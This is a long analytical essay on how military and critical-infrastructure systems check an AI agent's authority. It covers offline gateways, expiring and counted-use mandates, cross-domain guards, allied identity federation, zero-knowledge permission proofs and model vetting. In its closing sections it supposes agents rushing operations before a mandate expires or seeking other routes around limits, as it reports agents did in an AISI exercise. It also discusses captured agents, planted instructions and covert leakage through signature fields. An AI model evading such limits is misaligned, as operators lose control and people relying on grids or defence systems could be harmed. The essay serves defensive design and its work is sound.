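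The directive covers weapon systems whether or not they use AI, so it would not cover an agent that orders spare parts. It is less clear whether it covers software that chooses targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this requires a new definition. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described "agentic warfare" as an emerging term that people confuse with the established categories. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 version.

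A written policy also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

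## How authority is verified when the network is cut

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want a central decision point to check every request an agent makes. Local equipment can't reach that point when a ship is keeping radio silence, an enemy is jamming a vehicle's radio, or a storm has cut a substation's data line. The equipment then has to decide alone, using whatever information it had when contact ended.

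### What an isolated gateway cannot know

Suppose breaker 14 is at an island substation, and a storm cuts the island's data link at noon. The switching agent and the gateway both run on computers in the substation, and the agent's mandate lasts until 15:00. If the engineer revokes the mandate at 12:30, the revocation can't reach the gateway. The gateway therefore receives the same messages whether or not the mandate has been revoked, and any rule it follows will give the same answer when the agent sends a command at 13:20. A rule that accepts the command when the mandate is valid will also accept it after a revocation, and the only way to prevent that is to block the legitimate agent too.

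A signature can prove that a message is genuine but not that nobody has sent a later one, so better cryptography doesn't help. The distributor can only choose how old the gateway's information may get before the gateway refuses the agent's requests. A ten-minute limit would stop the agent soon after every cut, while a three-day limit would keep it working but give anyone who had taken it over up to three days to use it. An attacker who takes over an agent also has a good reason to jam the link, because that stops the revocation from reaching the gateway.

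The Australian guidance recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but also that they keep some functions running when others fail. On the island, a referral reaches nobody unless someone with authority is there.

Isolation can't give an agent more authority than it already had. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes an offline system that relies on this. Parties express trust by signing four kinds of statement: a claim of fact, an endorsement of another statement, a revocation of one earlier statement, and a "burn", which permanently ends the signer's identity. The verifier combines the statements the agent presents with any it has stored and discards those that a revocation or burn cancels. It then looks for an unbroken chain of endorsements from a party it trusts. It allows only what every link in that chain permits, and it never combines permissions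 from different chains.

If an attacker hides an endorsement, the chain breaks and the verifier refuses the request. If the attacker hides a revocation, the verifier keeps accepting an old permission, but that permission gets no wider. An isolated gateway that works correctly can therefore do no worse than honour every grant that existed when contact ended, so it is especially important to write narrow mandates before a cut.

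In Kuri's system, only the holder of a key can burn the identity that goes with it, so headquarters couldn't burn the identity of a captured vehicle. It could revoke its own endorsement of the vehicle, or have the vehicle sign a burn before the mission and keep the signed burn in a safe. Kuri has a working version in JavaScript. The core model has no clock and no way to deliver statements, so users have to add expiry times and distribution themselves.

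### NC2S, a system for unmanned vehicles

Some of the most relevant measurements come from NC2S, a system in which people, not AI agents, control unmanned vehicles. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes the system, which the Portuguese Military Academy and the Lisbon research centre INESC INOV developed for the Portuguese Army. Armies buy commercial unmanned vehicles because they are cheap and quick to obtain, but many of these vehicles use MAVLink, a control protocol with no authentication or encryption. Military radios protect the link, but they can't stop someone who has captured a control station from sending commands over it.

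NC2S separates identity from authority. An offline, physically isolated certificate authority issues an identity certificate to every control station, vehicle and commander's terminal. For each link, a tactical commander then signs a credential stating what one party may do to the other.

| Field in the credential | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Type | The kind of link, such as control station to vehicle |
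| Client's public key | Identifies the station that may connect |
| Server's public key | Identifies the vehicle that should accept it |
| Capacity string | Lists the permitted kinds of operation |
| Issue and expiry times | Set the period of validity |
| Commander's signature | Covers all the fields above |

Before a mission, the commander brings the equipment together and loads each device with its certificate and private key, the commander's public key, empty revocation lists and a mission policy. A vehicle can then verify a credential in the field without contacting anyone. The mission policy maps each capacity string to a list of permitted message types, and the vehicle checks every incoming message against that list. A small program in front of the vehicle's autopilot runs these checks, so the commercial autopilot software needs no changes.

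To withdraw a permission, the commander broadcasts a signed list of revoked credentials. Each device that receives a newer list stores it, passes it on and closes any session that relies on a revoked credential. To expel a captured device, the commander asks the certificate authority for a list that cancels the device's certificate.

In the NC2S threat model, an enemy can capture any device except the certificate authority and the commander's terminal, extract its keys, and delay the revocation lists. Until a list arrives, whoever holds a captured station can do anything its capacity string allows. NC2S limits this period by making both credentials and revocation lists expire. A vehicle without a current list won't accept a new credential, so an isolated vehicle eventually stops taking new controllers, even if nobody has told it that anything is wrong. In the paper, the vehicle makes this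 check when a credential arrives, so a captured station with an open session could probably keep it until its own credential expired.

The commander can hand a vehicle from one control station to another by revoking the first station's credential and connecting the second. If both stations are already connected, it is quicker to issue new credentials that give control to the second and leave the first able only to watch.

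| Measurement | Wi-Fi | Tactical radio on the commander's link |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a short message | 5.5 ms | 840 to 968 ms |
| Highest measured data rate | 73 megabits per second | 5 kilobits per second |
| Commander connects to a control station | 0.3 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Handover by revoking and reconnecting | 0.27 to 0.30 seconds | 1.2 to 1.8 seconds |
| Handover by changing capacity strings | 0.05 to 0.09 seconds | 0.97 to 1.84 seconds |

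The handover times don't include the time the commander takes to decide and press the buttons. They are much shorter than the 16 seconds for a first connection over the radio, presumably because the commander was already connected to the stations. Over the radio, the faster handover method lost most of its advantage.

A laptop stood in for the vehicle, and its link to the control station stayed on Wi-Fi throughout. The vehicle's reports needed about 32 kilobits per second, more than six times what the radio could carry, while the commander's traffic needed only about 250 bits per second. The tests show that this kind of authority check works over a very slow link, but they didn't include a long period with no link.

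The design also depends heavily on one commander, because subordinate commanders can relay credentials but can't issue them. A unit that loses contact with that commander can't renew its permissions. Rebolo and colleagues propose letting subordinates sign credentials within limits set for the mission. If an AI agent replaced the person at the control station, the capacity string would still block forbidden types of message. But an agent with permission to steer could steer the vehicle anywhere, because the string doesn't restrict the values inside a message.

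### Local copies of the identity service

The US military generally prepares for disconnection by keeping a copy of the identity service nearby. DoD CIO's *DoD Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Design* (2020) allows cut-off systems either to run identity services themselves or to use local ones that periodically copy data from the centre. In GovCIO Media's *DISA Boosts ICAM to Enhance Zero Trust*, Brian Hermann of DISA describes the same arrangement for deployed forces, who use the most recently synchronised data when they lose contact. If headquarters dismisses a technician an hour after the last synchronisation, the local copy will keep accepting the technician's credentials.

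The US Army has been trying to bring such services to units in the field. Walker (2024), in *OTA contract award moves Army closer to Zero Trust network security*, reports that the Army gave Akamai, an internet services company, a contract for prototypes in April 2024 and expected a larger rollout within 12 to 18 months. Federal News Network's *Army expands ICAM capabilities to the tactical edge* (2025), part of a series sponsored by the identity company Okta, reports that the work was still in its second phase of demonstrations in August 2025. The programme manager wanted to replace systems whose username and password were taped to the screen. An operational unit was trying the new services in field exercises, including under disconnected conditions.

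Those demonstrations were mainly about soldiers logging in. On paper, the 2020 design also covers programs that act for a person, and it lets the identity service name both the program and the person in one signed statement, which an AI agent would need. The central service may also change. In November 2026, DISA was looking for a company to build a new enterprise identity prototype, according to *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026).

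### Authority that shrinks with time

A local copy of the identity service treats a soldier or program the same way no matter how long the network has been cut. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a design for autonomous military sensors, instead reduces a device's authority the longer it is out of contact.

| Time since last verified contact | What the device may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | Everything approved before the mission |
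| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify objects and report, but not recommend attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its status |
| More than 72 hours | Protect itself and send a location signal |

Before the mission, commanders, lawyers and safety officers sign a policy package that sets these stages, along with limits on where the device may operate and how often it may act. One example allows at most three targeting recommendations an hour. A separate component that the AI can't bypass enforces the limits, and nobody can change the policy while the device is out of contact.

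This handles gradual risks well, such as outdated orders or a changing front line, but it does less against sudden capture. An enemy who takes the device in the first hour has almost a full day of complete authority left. The default stages also wouldn't suit the design's own example of ground sensors deployed for 30 days, although planners can set different times for each mission.

The paper contains calculations but no prototype. It estimates that the checks would take about 15 milliseconds per decision on a small processor. Quantum-resistant signatures would expand a sensor report from 123 bytes to 3,428. At the 5 kilobits per second that Rebolo and colleagues measured, sending the larger report would take about 5.5 seconds instead of 0.2. The design therefore reserves these signatures for important reports and protects routine ones with short shared-key codes.

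### Comparing the options

An operator can combine four ways of checking authority during a cut.

| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local decision point | Full checks on every request, with current local readings | Its lists of staff and revocations are out of date, and whoever captures it controls every decision |
| Mandates issued in advance | The gateway needs only a stored key and a clock | Each stays valid until it expires, whatever happens elsewhere |
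| Counted uses | A firm limit on the number of actions, even if the clock fails | An unusually busy day may exhaust the count |
| Local quorum | Several people or devices must agree, so one captured device isn't enough | Jamming can prevent them from reaching one another |

If the cut also separates two gateways that can operate the same equipment, they can't share one count of uses. The distributor would have to divide the allowance beforehand, for instance by giving each gateway six of twelve uses. One might then run out while the other still had several left.

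A quorum should require votes from a majority of all its members. If jamming splits five drones into groups of three and two, and a decision needs only two votes, both groups can act and might approve conflicting decisions. A threshold of three allows only the larger group to act, as long as no captured drone votes in both groups. The members of a quorum may also notice that a neighbour is behaving strangely, which a gateway on its own might miss. But they won't know about a revocation if none of them has received it.

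### A 72-hour disconnection

Suppose the distributor wants the switching agent to keep the island supplied for 72 hours without contact. The agent is allowed to operate six breakers and usually needs about 12 operations a day. The gateway accepts no more than one command a minute. At hour 10, after the agent has carried out five legitimate operations, an attacker takes over the agent and its key but not the gateway.

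The earlier bound on actions after withdrawal still applies, but the delay now lasts until the mandate expires. For several mandates that follow one another, the most commands the attacker can send is the sum, over all of them, of the smaller of

uses left and 60 × hours left.

| Arrangement | Most commands after capture | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|
| One 72-hour mandate with no limit on uses | 3,720 | None |
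| One 24-hour mandate with no limit on uses | 840 | The agent stops after the first day |
| One 72-hour mandate with 36 uses | 31 | A busy first day could use up the later days' share |
| Three 24-hour mandates with 12 uses each | 31, of which 7 can come before hour 24 | Unused operations don't carry over |
| Three 24-hour mandates with 12, 6 and 2 uses | 15, of which 7 can come before hour 24 | The agent does much less on the second and third days |

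The single 36-use mandate is riskier than the three equal daily mandates, although the total is the same. Under the single mandate, the attacker could send all 31 commands in about half an hour. Under the daily mandates, 24 of those commands would have to wait for later days, which gives staff on the island time to notice that something is wrong. If two of three local staff also had to release each new day's mandate, the attacker could send only seven commands unless staff released the next one.

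Daily mandates with local release seem best for an island with staff. An unattended site would have to rely on a shrinking allowance, which may leave the agent able to do little by the third day.

Seven commands could still black out the island, so the distributor should keep the gateway's check on physical conditions. This check works throughout the cut because it uses local meters. If the attacker also captures the gateway, none of these limits holds, and only the interlocks and the crew's padlocks remain.

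### Clocks

Expiry depends on a clock, and an isolated device may have no trustworthy source of time. An attacker who sets the clock back keeps an old mandate valid. Setting it forward could activate the second and third days' mandates early.

*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* proposes a tamper-detecting clock and a security-chip counter that can only increase. The device can also check its time against its neighbours' clocks, or against GPS when it is available. Many clocks reset to 1 January 1970 when their battery fails, and a badly written program might then calculate that no time had passed and restore full authority. The design therefore treats any time before the start of the mission as a sign of tampering and removes all authority. If a device lacks this hardware, the paper advises against relying on authority that shrinks over time for security-critical decisions.

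Clock errors can also block legitimate commands. NC2S discards messages whose timestamps fall outside a 400-millisecond window, to stop an enemy from replaying them. That window seems tight for a radio with an average one-way delay of about 400 milliseconds. A limit on the number of uses doesn't need a clock, but the count must survive a restart, and an attacker must not be able to restore an earlier copy of it from a backup.

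### Stopping or continuing at expiry

When the mandate runs out, the safest response depends on what the equipment is doing. On the island, the agent can stop, because the breakers stay in their current positions, protection relays still trip them during faults, and staff can switch them by hand. A drone can't stop in mid-air, so it needs an approved way to land or return. A water plant can't stop adding chlorine for two days, so a conventional controller has to take over.

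These fallbacks resemble the supervised return after a withdrawal, but they must not depend on a mandate that can expire. An enemy can also exploit a fallback. If a drone always flies home when it loses contact, an enemy can end every mission by jamming the link, then follow the drone to its base. Planners may prefer to let the drone continue a harmless task, such as observation, and forbid anything more serious.

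Nuclear weapons provide an older precedent for checking human authority at the device itself. A permissive action link is a coded lock in the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. The weapon can check the code without a network, but a unit that loses contact before receiving the code can't use the weapon even if the president wants it to.

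An expiring mandate instead lets the agent act until its authority runs out. For a few actions, such as removing the earth connection that protects a crew, the distributor might copy the nuclear lock and require a fresh code from a person each time. Once the code had reached the island, it would be as hard to withdraw as a mandate.

### Reconnecting

When the link returns, the gateway should receive all waiting revocations before it accepts another command from the agent. Otherwise, it could accept queued requests under a mandate that has already been withdrawn.

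Merging the revocations is fairly easy. In Kuri's system a new revocation can remove authority but never restore it, so two gateways that exchange all their statements and trust the same parties reach the same decisions, whatever order the statements arrive in. Merging the counts may reveal that two gateways together allowed more uses than the mandate permitted. The extra uses can't be undone, but the distributor learns that its division of the allowance failed.

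The logs are harder to combine because the island's clock may have drifted. Hash links preserve the order of events within each log but not between logs. If the gateway recorded the time of its last contact with the control room alongside every decision, an investigator could tell whether it accepted a command before the revocation could reach it or after receiving it.

*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* requires a returning device to upload its records, submit to a review of anything unusual and prove that its model is unchanged before it gets its authority back. These checks are sensible because somebody may have captured the device while nobody could monitor it. But proof that the model is unchanged doesn't rule out a malicious instruction in the agent's memory, so the distributor should clear or inspect that too. It should also take fresh readings of every breaker before it allows new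 switching, because staff on the mainland may have rerouted power while the network was cut.

### What remains untested for AI agents

There is little evidence about how an AI agent would behave under these limits. Rebolo and colleagues tested people's control of vehicles, the Army's field trials focused on soldiers, and the work on shrinking authority consists of calculations. An agent whose mandate expires at hour 24 might rush through its remaining operations at hour 23. One that runs out of uses might look for another route to the same goal, as agents did in the AISI exercise when they met obstacles. A gateway should block such attempts, but nobody from the control room would notice them at an isolated site.

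A useful trial would run an agent on a simulated grid for three days while cut off from the network, revoke its mandate partway through, and plant a malicious work order after the cut. Researchers could then count how many harmful commands got through and how much legitimate work the limits on its authority prevented. They could also test whether a quorum of agents protects the grid when all of them run on the same model and read the same false report.

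## How authority is verified on classified networks and among allies

Armed forces separate their networks so that secrets on one can't leak to another. An agent that needs something from another network therefore has to prove its authority across a boundary designed to let very little through.

The United States has three classification levels, defined by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A clearance makes a person eligible to read material up to a given level, but they must also need it for their work, a rule called need-to-know. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who manages tank repairs, for example, has no right to read about a submarine's route. The rule is awkward for agents because an agent that serves twenty officers may collect what each of them needs to know, and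 could pass it to others who don't need it.

The main US defence networks are separated by classification level. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, SIPRNet carries Secret material and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. Data moves between them through a gateway, often called a cross-domain solution or guard. The simplest kind is a one-way link with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so data cannot travel back. A two-way guard compares each message with a fixed format, checks its classification label and may hold it until a person releases it.

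### One request that has to cross

Suppose the distributor wants to cut power from 13:00 to 15:00 on a line that feeds an air base's radar. The radar has a generator, but the base doesn't want to depend on it during an important watch. The base's facilities agent deals with the distributor on the unclassified network, but the radar's schedule is on the Secret network. No public document describes how a US guard handles an agent's request, so the sequence below is only a plausible design.

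1. The facilities agent signs a request with three fields: the site, the start time and the end time. It attaches its mandate from the base's facilities officer.
2. A gateway on the unclassified network checks the signature and the mandate, because the records needed to check them are on that network.
3. The guard confirms that the request has exactly three fields, discards everything else and passes the fields up. Leaving out free text also keeps out most hidden instructions.
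4. The guard signs a new statement, with a key that the Secret network accepts, that the question came from the facilities office.
5. A scheduling agent on the Secret network, with its own identity and its own mandate to read the radar schedule, drafts an answer.
6. An officer or a fixed rule confirms that the answer is only "yes" or "no", and the guard sends it down.

The facilities agent's own credential never reaches the scheduling agent. Sending it up would do little to help answer any of the verifier's questions, for a different reason in each case.

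| Question | Difficulty on the Secret network |
|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Systems there may not accept the authority that issued its certificate |
| Who granted its authority? | The record of the facilities officer's duties is on the unclassified network |
| Does the grant cover this act? | It covers asking about power cuts, not reading the radar schedule |
| Is the grant still in force? | Checking for a withdrawal would take another trip through the guard |

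The base could solve the first difficulty by storing the unclassified authority's public key on the Secret network. Systems there could then verify the signature on the agent's certificate, but the other three answers would still be missing or out of date. The guard may also invalidate the agent's signature on a message, because a guard that rewrites messages into its own format changes the text that the agent signed.

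A compromised program on the Secret network could hide stolen information in the signature field of an answer sent to a less classified network. A signature looks like random data, so a guard that can't verify it wouldn't detect the leak. It is safer for the guard to strip the field and sign the answer itself, but both networks must then trust the guard. Anyone who took it over could forge a request or an answer.

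Rules for human logins show a similar separation. A memo on logging in to defence networks, DoD (2025), makes certificates the preferred method on both the unclassified and the Secret network, and lists the standard identity card separately from the token for Secret systems. It bars several other methods, including Microsoft's passkeys, from Secret systems. It allows some hardware keys there, but only after the person has logged on to the Secret network with an approved certificate.

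### The intelligence agencies' missing identity system

Agencies that work at the same classification level can also fail to recognise each other's agents. On 10 August 2026 Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference that the government had no unified identity system for agents across its agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that Cossa saw a conflict between AI agents and zero trust, an approach in which systems check every request, even from users already on the right network. Zero trust gives each user as little access as possible, while an agent that works independently may need broad access. Cossa thought a common identity system was the only way to reconcile the two.

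Breaking Defense describes the emerging requirement as a "digital birth certificate" for people, devices and AI agents. The phrase appears to be the outlet's, not Cossa's, and the article doesn't specify what the certificate would contain. An agent's certificate could usefully record who created the agent, which organisation owns it and which model it started with. Other agencies would also need a record of later changes to the agent and a mandate setting out what it may do.

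Cossa said that the community had funded development of a shared identity service and planned to start testing tools in operational settings that autumn. No public account of those tests seems to have appeared by early December. They may have gone ahead without publicity, been delayed or been changed.

Other parts of the government are also buying their own identity systems. The Defense Intelligence Agency asked companies in September for ideas on modernising its system, according to *DIA Issues RFI for Planned ICAM Modernization* (Bennet, 2026). DISA is seeking a new prototype for the unclassified and Secret networks. Mitchell reports that in the present system, the hub that lets staff of one service use another's systems causes "severe latency", and older authorisation software can't reassess a user's attributes as circumstances change. DISA wants the prototype to be tested on "security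 boundary crossings". The detailed requirements are not public, so it is unclear whether they include AI agents.

### What defence policy says about software

US defence policy covers credentials for software under the term "non-person entity", which includes devices and programs. A May 2023 instruction sets procedures for authenticating both people and non-person entities, according to Inside Defense's *DOD instruction on identity authentication for info systems* (2023). Instruction 8520.04, DoD (2024), covers what both may access on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, and on closed operational networks with no outside connection, including control systems and weapons systems. One subsection deals with non-person entities "acting as users", which would probably include AI agents. In its list of duties, the instruction treats AI as something for the chief digital and AI officer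 to govern, not as a kind of user.

Two later memos are less useful for verifying agents. DoD's *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2025) orders a single, centrally managed identity service for Secret networks. Systems must join the service by September 2027 unless they get an exception. The memo doesn't mention AI agents. The login memo of October 2025 expressly excludes non-person entities. *User Pillar*, part of NSA's zero-trust guidance, tells organisations to use authoritative sources of identity for both people and non-person entities, but its worked examples concern employees and contractors.

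Defence policy therefore covers agents as software but has no rules written for software that chooses its own actions. In *Identity-Centric Warfare*, Rosario, a Marine Corps captain who works on identity management, argues for closing that gap. Rosario imagines a military version of the procurement case in the Australian guidance. A staff agent that prepares supply orders still has the broad access it received as a prototype, and after it receives a corrupted input, nobody can establish who authorised its paperwork.

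Zero trust should eventually catch some of this, because every request would need a fresh check. The Pentagon's deadline for its basic "target level" is the end of September 2027 for ordinary IT on unclassified and Secret networks. For operational technology, *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a set of slides by a senior adviser in the Pentagon's zero-trust office, gives only a notional date of the 2030 financial year. *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (U.S. Army, 2025) reports that the department had completed 14% of the target-level activities as of February 2025, and that an official said shared identity services and data labelling needed to speed up. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Resnick expected a second zero-trust strategy, covering systems beyond IT, around March 2026. There is no public sign that the department has released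 it.

A recently reported breach suggests that meeting the deadline won't be enough. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) describes an intrusion into Cloud One, an Air Force platform built on zero-trust principles that handles pay, logistics and maintenance. One source said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part that manages the cloud. The department hasn't officially confirmed the attack. If the account is right, it matters for agents because an intruder who controls the software that manages permissions could issue a mandate instead of stealing one.

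### Harmless answers that add up to a secret

The base's guard releases only "yes" or "no", and a single "no" reveals little. But an agent that asked about all 84 two-hour slots in a week would learn the radar's whole pattern of important watches, even though each answer was acceptable to release. A person could do this too, but a clerk asking 84 questions would probably attract attention. An agent might ask them all in a minute, with no bad intent, while looking for the best time for a repair.

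Intelligence officers have long worried that harmless items could be combined in this way. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), defence researcher Josh Wallin warns that an adversary can work out sensitive facts from separately declassified pieces, and that AI may speed up the release of such pieces. The Pentagon's pilot began with a memo in early October that calls for a small deployment, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help decide how to classify information. Hundreds of officials now have the authority to make these decisions. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions.

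The pilot also matters for agents' authority because a gateway that enforces classification relies on labels. If the system marks a Secret document as unclassified, the gateway will let an agent have it, and every check will appear to have worked. But people already make many such mistakes. An Air Force notice describes high error rates and frequent over-classification, and Wallin thinks automation could reduce both.

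Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told the August conference that need-to-know limits on data can contain the damage from one person's mistake. Such limits apply to each item separately, so they don't stop an agent from combining items it is allowed to read. Muruaga's gateway comes closer to preventing this because it refuses forbidden combinations of actions, but it needs a list of those combinations. On a classified network, that list would indicate what the secrets are, so a gateway on the unclassified side couldn't store it.

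The base has more practical options. It could answer only requests backed by a real work order from the distributor and limit the number of questions per month across all its agents. It could also sometimes say "no" when the radar is idle, so that a refusal no longer reveals an important watch. This would delay some repairs for no visible reason, and the distributor's engineers would have to accept these delays.

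### A mandate that gives the operation away

A good mandate is specific, which is a drawback on a classified network. Suppose an agent has to order fuel for a raid. If its mandate names the commander, the airfield, the quantity and the date, any supply clerk who verifies it can work out roughly what is about to happen. Copies of the mandate may also remain in the logs of every system that checked it.

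The commander could replace the airfield's name with its hash. This fails if there are only a few hundred possible airfields, because the clerk can hash each name and look for a match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, but then a gateway that has to check the airfield needs the random number too. The commander could also give each system only the information it needs. The fuel depot would get the quantity and a reference number, and a separate system on the Secret network would confirm that the number belongs to a valid operation. The depot would then have to trust that system's answer, and an observer who saw fifty fuel mandates issued on one night could still tell that something was going on.

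### Auditors and suppliers without clearance

If the agent orders the wrong fuel, an auditor will want to know who authorised the purchase. The auditor may not be cleared to know about the raid, and the people who are cleared may be the ones under suspicion. If the log allows entries to be erased, as the one in *aiAuthZ* does, staff could erase those that describe the raid and still let the auditor verify the rest. But the auditor couldn't judge an approval that had been erased.

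The 2024 access instruction excludes systems run by special access programmes, which protect especially sensitive projects, and requires those systems to be managed independently. How those programmes identify agents, if they use any, is not public.

If the agent misbehaves, the model supplier's engineers may be the only people who could explain why, but they can't see the prompts or the logs without clearance. The customer could try to reproduce the fault with invented data on an unclassified copy of the system. That should work for a simple fault in a tool, but a failure that depends on the exact wording of a secret document might never appear in the copy.

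### Allies who trust people but not agents

Allied forces share networks and operations, so they need to accept each other's identities. They usually do this through federation, in which each country authenticates its own staff and sends the other a signed statement of who they are. Federal News Network's *DoD memo’s use cases clarify mission impact of new policies* describes this as the traditional arrangement for foreign partners. In the article, an engineer at Yubico, which makes security keys, calls issuing US identity cards to foreign partners "near impossible". The October 2025 memo now sets out other ways to authenticate partners' staff. Yubico stands to gain from this because its keys are on the approved list.

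Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Pentagon's hub for exchanging identities worked on the unclassified network, but no pilot had begun on the Secret one, where partners relied on older, more limited methods. The August 2025 memo on Secret networks makes DISA responsible for connecting the new identity service to partners' services. The 2024 access instruction leaves federated access for partners to "a future document".

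None of these texts sets out how one country should accept another's AI agent. Agreements within NATO or among the Five Eyes intelligence partners may do so, but no such agreement is public.

When a British officer uses an American system, the officer's clearance shows that British investigators have checked the officer's background under a process both governments know. An AI agent has no background to check, so creating a form for agents would not be enough. The American side would want to know which model the agent uses, who can change its instructions, where it runs and what it stores in memory, but the British side might regard those details as secret. Many documents also carry labels that limit them to citizens of named countries. It isn't obvious how to apply such a label to an agent that is controlled by a British officer, runs on an American company's model and keeps its memory on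 a server shared with a third country.

Until the allies settle such questions, they could accept requests from each other's people and have their own agents carry them out. A British officer would sign a request for a radar schedule, and an American agent under American rules would decide what to release. This is slower than direct contact between agents and requires a person in every exchange. The information may still leak later. Wallin worries that an adversary could get at shared material through an ally with weaker security, and an agent that shares faster would make that more likely.

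### Proving a permission without revealing it

Secret mandates, uncleared auditors and cautious allies all create a need to check a permission without learning the facts behind it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, can in principle allow this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype for agents in general. They don't discuss classified networks. The gateway receives four public values: the agent's identifier *id*, a fingerprint *h* of its planned actions, a number *n* that works only once, and a time *t*. The agent keeps its secret key *k*, a random number *r*, its attributes *a* and the plan itself private. The proof is meant to show that the agent knows private values for which

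H₁(k, r) = id, H₂(plan) = h and P(a, plan) = 1.

H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, and P is the policy, which outputs 1 if it permits the plan. The first condition ties the proof to one agent, the second ties it to one plan, and the third shows that the policy permits the plan. The gateway accepts the request if the proof is valid, it has not received *n* before, and *t* falls within an allowed window. In the fuel example, *a* might include the commander's clearance and the name of the raid, and the depot would learn neither.

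The guarantee holds only if nobody can break the hash functions or the proof system, Groth16, and the program that encodes the policy matches what the organisation intended. Groth16 also needs a one-off setup that involves secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Allies could run the setup jointly, so that nobody could forge proofs this way unless every participant kept or leaked its share. The gateway must be honest too, or it could accept the same proof twice.

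On a desktop computer, producing a proof took about 352 milliseconds, after 62 milliseconds of preparation, and checking it took 309 milliseconds. These averages come from 20 runs and include the time to start the software, so a gateway that runs continuously would probably be faster. A proof is 805 bytes and would take about 1.3 seconds to send over the tactical radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested, which is acceptable for ordering fuel.

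The prototype is much further from use than those figures suggest. Its published conditions don't require anyone to have certified the agent's attributes, so an agent could enter "Top Secret" as its own clearance and produce a valid proof. A usable version would also have to prove that the attributes were signed by someone entitled to issue them. The program's size is also puzzling. It has 531 arithmetic constraints, but SHA-256, the function it names for fingerprinting plans, normally takes tens of thousands. The software presumably computes the fingerprint outside the proof, in which case the proof wouldn't show that the plan behind the fingerprint satisfies the policy.

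Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list ten limitations in their work. Nobody has independently audited the program, it can't yet take current circumstances into account, and they haven't tested it on a delegation chain. The program has to be rebuilt whenever the policy changes. They stress that a valid proof shows only that a plan was permitted, and that the system may then carry out something else. Groth16 is also vulnerable to a future quantum computer, which alone would probably rule it out for new US national security systems, since these must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027.

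A zero-knowledge proof can't hide everything. It can conceal the reason for a fuel delivery, but the depot must still know how much to deliver and where.

### Bringing a model into a closed network

All of this assumes that somebody has decided to trust the model inside the agent, and the Pentagon wants that decision made quickly. In a January 2026 strategy, it promised leading commercial models to about 3 million military and civilian staff at several classification levels, along with a playbook for deploying agents, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the strategy also sets a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement. This presumably means that new models should reach the department within a month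 of release. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on classified networks, according to S2i2's *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks* (2026), a commentary for government IT staff.

Little is public about how classified networks vet a model. A cautious site might first check the supplier's signature on the files and refuse any file format that can carry hidden program code. It would then run the model on an isolated machine, with invented secrets and planted instructions, to see what it leaked. An official would approve the fingerprint of the tested files, and the closed network would load only files that matched it. Attestation could later confirm that the network was still running the approved files.

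Some testing happens before a model reaches a classified network. The NSA has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, but the agency's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agency has examined a particular model beforehand.

A guide published by GovExec and linked to Amazon's cloud business recommends a new authorisation after any major model update. With a month or less for each new version, a site would have little time to repeat its tests. It could keep the old version in charge of anything consequential, run the new one alongside it without any authority, and compare their requests for a few weeks. At the base, two scheduling agents would read the same radar schedule, and the guard would accept answers only from the old one.
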